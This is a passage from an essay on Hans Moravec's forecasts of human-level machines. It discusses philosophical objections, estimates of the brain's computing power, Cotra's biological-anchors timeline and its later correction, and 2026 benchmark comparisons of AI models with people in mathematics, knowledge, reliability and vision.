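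The objection has more force against Moravec's surgeon, who has to model one particular brain. In a system as sensitive as the brain, tiny errors in the program might grow until its outputs no longer matched those of the tissue. A defender could answer that the match need not be perfect, because living brains are noisy and a patient remains herself after a bad night's sleep or a cup of coffee. The program would still have to stay within the range of variation she could have shown without the surgery, and nobody knows how hard that would be.

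### Objections to matching experience

In a 1999 review of Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for The New York Review of Books, Searle assumed for the sake of argument that computers would do everything Kurzweil said they would. He thought this had no bearing on whether they would be conscious, because simulating a process is different from duplicating it. A perfect computer simulation of the stomach would not digest a pizza, and he saw no more reason to expect a perfect simulation of the brain to be conscious.

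Searle supported this with a chess version of his story about the man answering letters in Chinese. A man who knows nothing of chess sits in a room, receives symbols that mean nothing to him, and looks up in a book which symbols to pass back. With a good enough book he wins chess games, but he doesn't understand chess. Searle concluded that no computer understands chess merely by running a program that works this way. That included Deep Blue, the IBM machine that had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov by examining 200 million positions a second.

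Kurzweil replied in a letter that The New York Review of Books printed the following month. He wrote that the man is only one component, and that the understanding lies in the whole pattern of the program and its notes: "I understand English, but none of my neurons do." Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, made the same point, estimating that the man would need perhaps 50,000 years of rote work to produce each second of intelligent conversation. Searle answered that the quantity of symbols makes no difference, because neither the man nor the whole system has any way of getting from the symbols to what they mean.

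Neither side proved its case. Searle's story shows that the man doesn't understand, but a reader's hunch about a process that takes 50,000 years per second is poor evidence about the system the man belongs to. Kurzweil and Moravec gave no independent reason to think that the pattern does understand. Moravec also accepted a strange consequence of his position. If having a mind is a matter of being interpretable in the right way, then the moving particles of a rock have a mind under some very complicated interpretation. The philosopher Hilary Putnam, who had once championed this view, abandoned it because of that consequence.

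Kurzweil said that he had in mind a "functionally equivalent re-creation", like an artificial stomach that really digests. Searle objected that the phrase obscures whether the re-creation produces the behavior or the consciousness. Whether a simulation is enough depends on what the function produces. A simulated calculator does real sums because a sum is information, but a simulated kidney doesn't clean blood. Diagnosis, planning and conversation also produce information, so a program can really do them. Functionalists think a program could produce consciousness in the same way, whereas Searle thought that simulating consciousness wouldn't produce it, just as simulating a kidney doesn't clean blood.

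Searle wrote that a device with a different chemistry from the brain's could in principle be conscious if it duplicated the brain's power to cause consciousness, much as an artificial heart duplicates the power to pump. When Kurzweil cited implants for deafness as the start of a gradual replacement, Searle replied that Kurzweil had given up his claim that only computation matters, because an implant has physical effects on living nerves. The same reply applies to Moravec's operation. At first the program drives electrodes that act on a mostly living brain, but each layer removed leaves less tissue for them to act on, and by the end only the program is left.

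In *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness may depend on being alive. A computer's program can be copied to another machine, but a brain's activity can't be cleanly separated from its material, because a neuron's activity continually alters its own structure and chemistry. Seth also argues that the brain's most basic job is to keep the body alive by predicting and regulating variables such as heartbeat and blood chemistry, and that emotion and the sense of being a self grow out of this. The regulation extends down to the metabolism of single cells. He therefore doubts that even the first step of gradual replacement makes sense, since some neurons may fire partly to deal with waste from their own metabolism, and an exact substitute would then need a metabolism too. Campero and colleagues mention a related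 difficulty with a perfect silicon duplicate of a person, which would breathe in oxygen and breathe out silicon dioxide, or sand, instead of carbon dioxide.

A functionalist can answer that the substitute has to copy only the effects that matter to the mind, and that waste disposal may not be among them. Every being that people confidently regard as conscious is alive, but every one also evolved on Earth and contains carbon, so we can't tell from these examples which shared feature is necessary. Seth does not claim to have proved that the necessary feature is life. His view is also compatible with some artificial minds, since engineers might build something that is alive. Bernal would not have objected to that, since he counted designed assemblies of living organs as artificial.

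If Searle or Seth is right, Moravec's robots could still take over every essential task, because neither argument implies that they would lack any ability an employer would pay for. But Moravec's patient could die on the operating table while the machine in the new body reported that everything had gone well.

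## Estimating when computers would equal the brain

Moravec estimated when machines could replace a whole person by estimating how much computing a brain does and then working out when that much would be cheap enough to put in a robot. He measured computing in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is one elementary step such as adding two numbers.

### From the retina to the whole brain

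He began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understood it better than most of the nervous system, and robot builders had already written programs that did some of the same work. As Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, explained, the retina sends its results to the brain along about a million nerve fibers. Each fiber reports on one small patch of the image, signaling either an edge (a difference in brightness between neighboring points) or motion (a difference from one moment to the next). The retina seems to process about ten images a second, and robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Multiplying these gives the computing power of a retina:

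1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1,000,000,000 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS

A human brain is about 100,000 times as large as a retina, so Moravec multiplied again and got 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

Moravec's estimate allows only 1,000 instructions a second for each of the brain's roughly 100 billion neurons. He conceded that this was probably too few to simulate a neuron, which can fire a thousand precisely timed pulses in a second. He had in mind an efficient program that does the job of a thousand neurons together without copying any of them. His figure therefore applies to an artificial counterpart of the brain. The surgeon in his thought experiment, who has to reproduce a particular patient's tissue, might need far more computing power.

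Moravec thought that chess supported the estimate. An ordinary computer would have needed about 16,000 instructions to examine each of the 200 million positions that Deep Blue examined every second. For chess, Deep Blue was therefore equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, or a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, in which case the two should have been closely matched, as they were. But nobody has measured that fraction. If the brain's true figure were ten times lower, a supporter could just as plausibly say that Kasparov was using a third of his brain.

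Moravec also checked his estimate against the brain's memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the junctions between neurons) stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers have usually had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS, so this figure agrees with his estimate of 100 million MIPS. The agreement depends on the value of one byte per synapse, which Moravec simply assumed.

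The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith examined Moravec's retina calculation in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He pointed out that the retina does much more than find edges and motion. It also anticipates where a moving object is going, signals when something expected fails to appear, and adjusts to light levels that vary about a billionfold over a day. Neural networks that predict the retina's output from natural images need roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations a second, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. Carlsmith gave those networks little weight because their builders had not tried to make them as small as possible. He also thought it unlikely that the functions Moravec had left out would need ten thousand times as much computing as the ones he had included.

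Scaling up from the retina to the brain adds another uncertainty, because the difference in size can be measured in several ways. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that he had scaled by the number of neurons for *Mind Children* and got 10¹³ operations a second. For his next book, *Robot*, he scaled by volume instead, because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got ten times as much. Anders Sandberg, who studies the possibility of emulating brains on computers, objected that the two tissues are built too differently to compare by volume, and preferred to count neurons.

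Counting neurons doesn't produce a single estimate either. Moravec's 1998 figures were 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, a ratio of 1,000, which would give only 10¹² for the brain. To get 10¹³, he needed a ratio of 10,000. Carlsmith allowed any ratio from 1,000 to 10,000, since the ratio depends partly on whether the retina's light-sensitive cells are counted. He also tried scaling by synapses, which gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. The same estimate for the retina can therefore produce totals for the brain that differ a thousandfold.

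### Forty-five years of postponement

Moravec's 2004 note also sets out how his forecasts had changed since the 1970s.

| When he made the estimate | Basis | Operations per second | Machine he had in mind | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Switching operations in the brain | 10¹² | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | Mid-1980s |
| Late 1970s | The same | 10¹² | A supercomputer, if people tried as hard as the weapons laboratories did | Late 1990s |
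| Mid-1980s, for *Mind Children* | Retina, scaled by neurons | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s, for *Robot* | Retina, scaled by volume | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

Moravec's rising estimates of the brain's power explain only a small part of the delay in his forecast. On the chart he drew in 1974, the cost of a transistor had been falling a hundredfold every decade. At that rate, needing a hundred times as much computing would have delayed the date by ten years, but it moved by about forty-five.

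Most of the delay came from Moravec's lower target price. Cutting the price from a few billion dollars to $1,000 is a reduction of a few millionfold, which takes more than thirty years at the same rate. In 1974 Moravec imagined a project on the scale of the Apollo program. By the 1990s he no longer expected governments to fund the work and was waiting until an artificial brain cost about as much as a home computer. He saw no point in tying up a $20 million machine to do what "millions of inexpensive original-model humans" could already do.

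That threshold was probably too strict. Katja Grace, who later led the surveys of AI researchers, calculated that Moravec's $1,000 brain would cost about 16 cents an hour if used forty hours a week for a few years (Grace 2015). An employer would pay far more than that. Grace estimated that a machine that lasted three years and replaced a $50-an-hour worker should be worth about $1 million, presumably because it could work day and night. Raising the price limit from $1,000 to $1 million brings the date forward by a bit more than a decade.

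### Counting signals, and what the hardware costs now

Carlsmith put more weight on a different method, which counts the signals passing between neurons. He measured computing in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he estimated that an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. If a program needs between 1 and 100 FLOP to work out the effect of each signal, it needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second for the whole brain. Carlsmith thought that fairly simple models of learning, and of what makes a neuron fire, would fit into the same range.

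Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP a second would more likely than not be enough to do everything the brain does, given the right software, and that there was less than a 10 percent chance of needing more than 10²¹. He also warned that neuroscientists had reached no consensus. Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions a second is about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP a second by Grace's conversion, which is near the bottom of Carlsmith's range, while Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁶ is near the top.

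Counting components can go badly wrong when nobody knows how the machine works. Carlsmith illustrated this with the V100, an Nvidia chip with about 20 billion transistors that switch a billion times a second. An investigator who counted each switch as one operation would conclude that the chip does 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. It actually does about 10¹⁴, so the estimate would be about 200,000 times too high.

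Other researchers have produced much larger numbers for the brain. Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose estimates Grace reported, put emulation at 10¹⁸, 10²² or 10²⁵ FLOP a second, depending on how much biological detail the program has to include. Machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers compared the chemical and electrical steps by which neurons process information with an artificial neural network. Dettmers (2015) used the resulting estimate of the brain's computing power to argue that a technological singularity (a runaway acceleration of progress) was unlikely this century. But these figures are for copying the brain's mechanisms, which may take far more computation than performing the same functions, just as simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator takes far more computation than adding.

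In 2026, computing power on the scale of the middle estimates is no longer expensive. Nvidia's H100 chip, on sale since 2022, does about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at the precision AI programs use. It costs roughly $30,000 to buy or a few dollars an hour to rent, so on Carlsmith's central estimate, hardware that matches the brain costs less than employing most workers. An estimate of 10¹⁷ would require a hundred such chips, and 10²¹ would require a million, costing about $30 billion.

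A gaming graphics card can meet Moravec's lower estimate of the computing speed needed to match the brain. Nvidia launched the RTX 5070 in 2025 at a list price of $549 and rates it at about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP a second. But the card has only 12 gigabytes of memory, and Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take 100 million megabytes, over eight thousand times as much. Carlsmith raised the same concern about memory for his own estimates, because a processor sits idle when it can't get data in time.

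### From a cost curve to a date

A forecaster who has set a target for computing power can estimate the date from how far current computers fall short of it and how fast they improve. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, reported that personal computers had passed 100 MIPS in 1997. His target of 100 million MIPS was a million times higher, or about twenty doublings. Computers would reach that target in 2037 if their power doubled every two years, as it had from the 1950s to the 1970s. They would reach it in 2027 at the 1980s rate of doubling every eighteen months, and in 2017 at the late 1990s rate of doubling every year.

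Moravec himself estimated the 2020s, which was later than the earliest of these estimates. By 2009, according to Grace, he thought that computing costs were falling more slowly and that computers would need another twenty or thirty years to match the brain. Grace knew of no evidence for the slowdown and found that prices in 2015 were close to his earlier projection.

Kurzweil trusted the curve because he believed that technology speeds up by building on its own results, a principle he called the law of accelerating returns. Any one technology improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off as it nears its limits, tracing an S-curve. But computing moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, with each new technology taking over as the old one slowed. Joined end to end, the S-curves form one long rising curve. Moravec's graph even seemed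 to show the growth rate rising, with the doubling time falling from two years to one.

The physicist Theodore Modis objected that natural growth does not stay exponential. He argued that a curve like Kurzweil's is the early part of a single, larger S-curve. The two are very hard to tell apart early on, especially in noisy data. In the standard equation for an S-curve, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling has been reached, so something at a tenth of its ceiling is still growing at 90 percent of its original rate.

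Modis's objection counts against Moravec's forecast only if growth stops before the twenty more doublings that Moravec needed. Modis must be right that growth will stop eventually, because nothing physical grows forever. But Moravec could cite the mid-1970s, when the finest details on chips were three micrometers across and experienced engineers warned that chips were about to stop improving. Chipmakers then improved them faster than before. When new warnings appeared in 1996, Moravec replied that laboratories already had solutions and that industry would pay for them when it had to.

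He was right about the computing power but wrong about how engineers would achieve it. He expected components that exploit quantum interference to gradually replace conventional transistors. Instead, manufacturers kept shrinking and redesigning the transistor, and put thousands of simple processors on one chip to draw video game graphics. Those chips also suited neural networks very well. This fits the pattern Kurzweil described, in which a new approach replaces one that has reached its limits. The pattern has held five or six times and will probably continue, but that isn't guaranteed.

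### Computing power and software

The most common objection is that a fast computer is useless without a program. McCarthy, Moravec's doctoral supervisor, believed that the machines of the early 1970s were already fast enough for human-level intelligence. He thought the field lacked theory, and joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, raised a similar objection against Kurzweil in 2006. He argued that even if every curve in Kurzweil's book was right, researchers with cheaper computing would still not know what to compute. Kurzweil's answer was that neuroscientists would scan the brain in ever finer detail and programmers would copy its methods.

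Moravec argued that programs tend to improve when researchers get better computers. He wrote that a vision program could follow a white line at 1 MIPS, track a patch of gray at 10, and follow a road at 100. He blamed AI's disappointing record on a lack of money. The price of computing fell enormously between 1960 and 1990, but laboratories' budgets fell with it, and a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS in 1990. He thought researchers had been trying to produce human behavior on computers with the power of an insect's brain.

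Grace's calculation is a rough test of how far hardware alone could go. Grace found that, by Moravec's estimate, enough computing to run a brain already cost only about $3 an hour in 2015. If that estimate had been right and hardware had mattered much more than software, the robot revolution would have been under way. It wasn't, so at least one of the two assumptions was false. Anyone who had expected brain-like machines as soon as the hardware was available would have been wrong by at least a decade.

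Later developments favored Moravec more than McCarthy. Large neural networks that learned from examples, as the face-recognition programs did, kept improving with more training. Training turns computing power and data into software, so more hardware can supply some of the missing program.

Training a system takes far more computing power than running it afterward. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, noted that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played about five million games of Go in training. His longer report gave the example of an image classifier that used about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture but about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a billion times as many, to learn how. Moravec recognized that training would need bigger machines, but the factory computers he imagined for it were only about a thousand times as powerful as the ones inside the robots. A forecaster who wants a date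 for human-level machines therefore has to start with the speed of the brain and then estimate how much computing power training would take.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, took up that problem in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), which runs to more than 200 pages with its appendices. Cotra warned that the report might well contain errors and asked readers not to spread its headline graphs without the context. It still became one of the most influential AI forecasts of its time.

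Cotra forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This differs from both Moravec's claim about every essential function and the surveys' HLMI, because AI could transform the world while still lacking good robotic hands. She asked when some developer could afford the computation needed to train such a system.

Cotra estimated the amount of computation from biological anchors, quantities in biology that might indicate how much it takes to produce an intelligent mind. The research group Epoch AI has summarized them. The lowest anchor is everything one brain computes between birth and age 32. At 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for about a billion seconds, this comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra's median was much higher, at 10²⁸ FLOP, partly because human designs are usually less efficient than nature's and partly because a low figure would have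 implied that existing systems should already be transformative. The highest anchor is all the computing done by all nervous systems since the first neurons evolved. For this she assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, each computing about as much as a nematode worm.

Cotra gave the most weight to the anchors in between. These assume a neural network that does about as much computing per second of experience as a brain does, and estimate how much experience it needs. That depends on the horizon, the time it takes to find out whether a change to the network has made it better or worse. The horizon is almost zero for a program learning to predict the next word, but might be years for one learning to run a company. Cotra considered horizons from one second to a billion seconds (about 32 years). Another anchor assumes that the network has only as many adjustable numbers as the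 human genome has bytes.

The table gives her median and weight for each anchor. The last two columns extrapolate from GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, which took about 10²³ FLOP to train. They show when training compute would reach each median if it grew steadily at either of two rates.

| Anchor | Median FLOP | Weight | Year reached at 3.6-fold annual growth | Year reached at 10.7-fold annual growth |
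|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2029 | 2025 |
| Neural network, short horizon (up to 17 minutes) | 10³² | 15% | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | 2038 | 2030 |
| Neural network, medium horizon (up to 12 days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2041 | 2031 |
| Neural network, long horizon (up to 32 years) | 10³⁷ | 20% | 2045 | 2034 |
| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2052 | 2037 |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10 percent to the possibility that every anchor was too low. A computer running at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP a second would take about three trillion years to perform 10³⁵ FLOP.

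For the other half of the calculation, Cotra had to forecast what developers could afford. Tom Davidson, who extended her model in a 2023 report for Coefficient Giving, wrote the relationship as a product:

effective compute = quality of the software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Effective compute is the computation available for training, multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. A new method that reaches the same result with half the computation therefore doubles effective compute. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. Cotra also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1 percent of the largest economy's output.

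Combining the two halves gave about an 8 percent chance of transformative AI before 2030 and 47 percent before 2050. The model's median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Cotra (2022) later wrote that these results had been close to her overall view.

### The growth rate that was wrong

By 2026 that median looked about twenty years too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander examined why, using John Crox's comparison of the model's assumptions with what had since happened. Cotra and Davidson had done well at predicting the price of computation and how much companies would spend on it, and so had foreseen much of the boom in data centers. Their big mistake was expecting algorithms to improve by about 30 percent a year, when Epoch AI estimated that their efficiency had tripled every year.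 Because the amount of computation had also grown 3.6-fold a year, effective compute had grown about 10.7-fold annually. Alexander says the forecasters had expected it to grow 3.6-fold.

A small difference in a growth rate matters a great deal over a large gap. Alexander put the gap at about twelve orders of magnitude, meaning that effective compute had to grow by a factor of 10¹². The number of years this takes is 12 divided by the logarithm (to base 10) of the annual growth:

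- at 3.6-fold growth, 12 ÷ 0.556 = 21.6 years, or about 2042
- at 10.7-fold growth, 12 ÷ 1.029 = 11.7 years, or about 2032

The first date is still earlier than Cotra's median because she assumes slower growth after 2025. The doubling times in Epoch AI's summary combine to give only about 2.5-fold growth a year. At that rate, twelve orders of magnitude take thirty years, which moves the date to 2050.

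Cotra had said that algorithms were the part she had studied least. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a well-known 2012 program had halved every sixteen months, an improvement of about 68 percent a year. She lowered this figure because researchers had been aiming directly at that benchmark, and she expected slower progress on a broader task. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 classifier had become an easy one. Her adjustment therefore went in the wrong direction, and even the unadjusted figure was much too low.

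Alexander reports that Davidson's version of the model gave 2030 when Crox put in Epoch AI's figures. Correcting the growth rate alone moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change came from a second, more debatable revision, which cut the computation needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, based on how much research work the AI of 2024 could already do. Saying only that the corrected model gives 2030 therefore makes the original seem more accurate than it was.

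The forecast also depends on continued growth. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training runs can't grow faster than the supply of chips for long unless they take an ever larger share of it. If computation for training had grown 2.5-fold a year from the beginning, with algorithmic efficiency still tripling, the twelve orders of magnitude would have taken about 13.7 years instead of 11.7. A slowdown of that size would not be enough to support a date in the 2050s, but a halt in spending or in algorithmic progress might be.

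### The dispute over the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had attacked the report in a 2021 essay, "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works". He argued that the computation a brain performs has no known connection with the computation a differently designed machine needs. A brain also runs on about 20 watts, he pointed out, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He expected new ideas to change the amount of computation required in ways that a steady rate of algorithmic progress could not capture. He thought that if current methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first.

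The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist objected instead that the biology was mostly irrelevant to the conclusion. If computing keeps getting exponentially cheaper, developers can eventually afford almost any amount of it, even enough to rerun evolution. Nostalgebraist therefore thought the conclusion depended on Moore's law, the long-running trend toward more transistors on a chip, and that the report's elaborate structure hid how much it relied on one or two rough guesses. Nostalgebraist briefly mentioned the forecast for algorithms as another such guess.

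In 2026 Alexander concluded that Cotra's method had proved better than her date. AI had improved mainly because developers used more effective compute, as she had assumed and many of her critics had doubted. The odd anchors had little effect on the result, since the highest and lowest roughly canceled out, and a model with only the human brain and a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same answer. He thought Nostalgebraist was wrong about Moore's law but right that the result depended on a few weak numbers. He also agreed with Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, that Cotra had made the model too confident by using single values for the rates of progress instead of ranges. The model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates that many forecasters now consider the most likely.

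The faster effective compute grows, the less it matters which anchor is right. In the table of anchors, the short-horizon and long-horizon dates are nine years apart at 3.6-fold growth but only five at 10.7-fold growth. This supports Alexander on one point, but it also supports Nostalgebraist, because it means the date depends less on the comparison with the brain than on the trend.

Critics of Alexander's assessment judged the report more harshly. They compared it to an economist's forecast of 2.5 percent growth that allows a 10 percent chance that the Second Coming ends the economy and a 10 percent chance that aliens arrive with gifts. The extremes would cancel out, but the government would be right to question how the economist chose the middle figure. The same critics argued that the kind of shift Yudkowsky predicted had already happened. From 2024, developers got large gains by letting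 models work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-5 probably took only a few times as much computation to train as GPT-4, whereas each earlier model in the series had taken about a hundred times as much as its predecessor. Cotra's model tracks computation used in training, so it would not capture this kind of progress.

Alexander had considered that shift and thought it too small to count. His defenders add that long reasoning costs money every time a model is used, so it can't keep replacing growth in training. That seems right for the next ten orders of magnitude but less so for the last few years, when some of the progress that made 2050 look late came from a source the forecast didn't include.

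Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about the date, though he ran less risk of being wrong because "sooner than 2050" covers many possible years, whereas Cotra published numbers that others could check and correct. A corrected version of her forecast gives about 2030, but this is not strong evidence for her method. Alexander observes that 2030 matches what people in the field now expect, but they know the same growth figures and had seen the new models before anyone made the correction.

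Some forecasters have since stopped using the brain to set the target. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) still uses effective compute but estimates how much AI will need by extrapolating from tests. Its main source is the research organization METR, which measures the length of software tasks, in hours of a skilled person's time, that AI systems can complete half the time. The project considers these measurements better evidence than any comparison with biology. Moravec had no such measurements in 1988, when machines could do so few of the things people do that the brain was the only working example to measure against.

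## Mental functions in 2026

Machines now do so many mental tasks that researchers can compare them with people directly, without first estimating the brain's computing power. The results vary widely by function. A machine may lack an ability and fail on every try, or it may have the ability but succeed only on some tries. For some functions, nobody has a test good enough to measure the gap between machines and people.

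### Mathematics

In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed a tight limit on how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. His conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, went unproved for 167 years. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved it. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians ran several proof-checkers on the code and announced the next day that all the steps were valid. In September, OpenAI had solved another famous problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

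Alpöge steered Claude's work on the proof, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). He started with an easier version of the problem, then moved to a setting in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Because he guided the work, the proof doesn't show what an unaided machine can do, which is the subject of Grace and colleagues' surveys. Test scores are better evidence of that. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems.

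Machines are much worse at explaining what they have proved than at proving it. Alpöge's attempt at a human-readable version of the proof ran past 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Mathematicians want a proof partly to learn why a statement is true, and so far this one has taught them very little about that. Machines have caught up with all but a few people, if any, at proving things, but they still lag behind people at explaining them. FrontierMath can't measure that gap because it scores only the answers.

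### Expert knowledge

Specialists in dozens of subjects wrote the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam to be very hard but have definite answers. When it came out in early 2025, the best model scored 8 percent. In February 2026 Nguyen, one of the contributors, still said of the gap between AI and human intelligence that "it remains wide" (Texas A&M, 2026). Nine months later Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The model had tools, which may account for some of the rise, but hardly most of it.

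No single person could come close to that score, since nobody is a specialist in dozens of subjects. Little of the gap between machines and experts is left in recalling and reasoning about known facts. But the exam's makers, quoted in a University of Sydney article (2026), wrote that high accuracy would demonstrate "expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions" and would not alone show that a model could do research by itself. The exam doesn't measure the rest of an expert's work, such as a doctor working out which question to ask about a sore hip.

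### Best and dependable performance

A system's best performance is what it achieves on at least one of several tries, and its dependable performance is what it achieves on every try. The best is good enough when someone can easily pick out the successes, which is why mathematics suits machines so well. Claude could have made any number of failed attempts on the way to the Riemann proof, and they would have wasted only time and money, because Lean accepts only valid steps. A pharmacy that used a program to read prescriptions would need dependable performance, because it could find the misread ones only by rereading them all.

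A forecast that machines will replace people depends on the machines being reliable. If everything a machine does has to be checked, the employer must still pay someone to check it. Errors also build up over a long job. A machine that gets each step right 97 percent of the time, with nothing to catch its mistakes, will complete twenty steps without an error only 54 percent of the time (0.97²⁰).

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures this with 544 questions that people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. To pass a family, a model has to answer all four questions correctly on each of four tries. The table gives the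 results for the five best of the 18 models.

| Model | Right on a single try | Families passed | Mathematical and symbolic families passed | Vision families passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |

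These models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try but passed only 86 percent of the families on average. The differences between models are also larger on families. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on families.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models rarely fail for lack of ability, because each of the top five got at least one answer right in every family. This is a lenient test, since a model can pass it even if it always fails one of a family's four variants. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.9 percent of the questions correctly at least once in four tries and 97.5 percent correctly all four times, so most of the questions it missed, it missed every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong only sometimes, and half from questions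 that it always got wrong, which reflects a lack of ability on those particular variants.

People make mistakes on easy questions too. Kelly and colleagues gave each original question to four people with pen and paper, and dropped any that more than one missed. People answered 90.8 percent of the remaining questions correctly, which is below the best models' single-try scores. Nobody tested people on the variants or asked them to repeat their answers. If people's mistakes were random, they would get four questions in a row right only 68 percent of the time (0.908⁴), so the models' 86 percent may not be below the human level. The exam is also harder on models than ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong.

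People and models do badly on different tasks. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects was one of people's best tasks and one of the models' worst. Supervisors tend to check the work they would find difficult themselves, so they may miss a model's mistakes on tasks that people find easy.

The remaining gap in language is small and concerns reliability. The nine best models passed between 83 and 97 percent on question families without pictures. In 8 percent of all wrong answers, the model had either answered a more familiar version of the question, such as the original version of a well-known riddle with one detail changed, or accepted a false premise. People also make these mistakes. Three of the four people asked about an event that never happened named a real treaty.

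### Visual perception

Errors of visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path, or miscounted objects, and they struggled with objects that partly hide one another, such as keys bunched on a ring. Longer reasoning hardly helped with vision tasks. When Kelly and colleagues switched Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low reasoning effort, the share of mathematical and symbolic families it passed fell from 97.5 to 55.1 percent, but the share of vision families it passed fell only from 69.9 to 66.8 percent.

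*An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) found a far larger gap. Its 85 problems, such as counting tangled loops, require looking over an image repeatedly. Three people averaged 96.1 percent. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6 percent, and none of the six solved any of the tangled-loop problems, which shows that the models lack the ability and weren't just unlucky.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced those models, and vision is improving fast. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 30.5 percent of the vision families in *Humanity's First Exam*, and its successor, Fable 5.2, passed 62.4 percent. Vision is still the mental function with the clearest evidence of a gap in ability.

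### Long independent work

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, not how long the model can work without supervision. The horizon is much shorter when the required success rate is higher. tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success but only 25 minutes at 80 percent.

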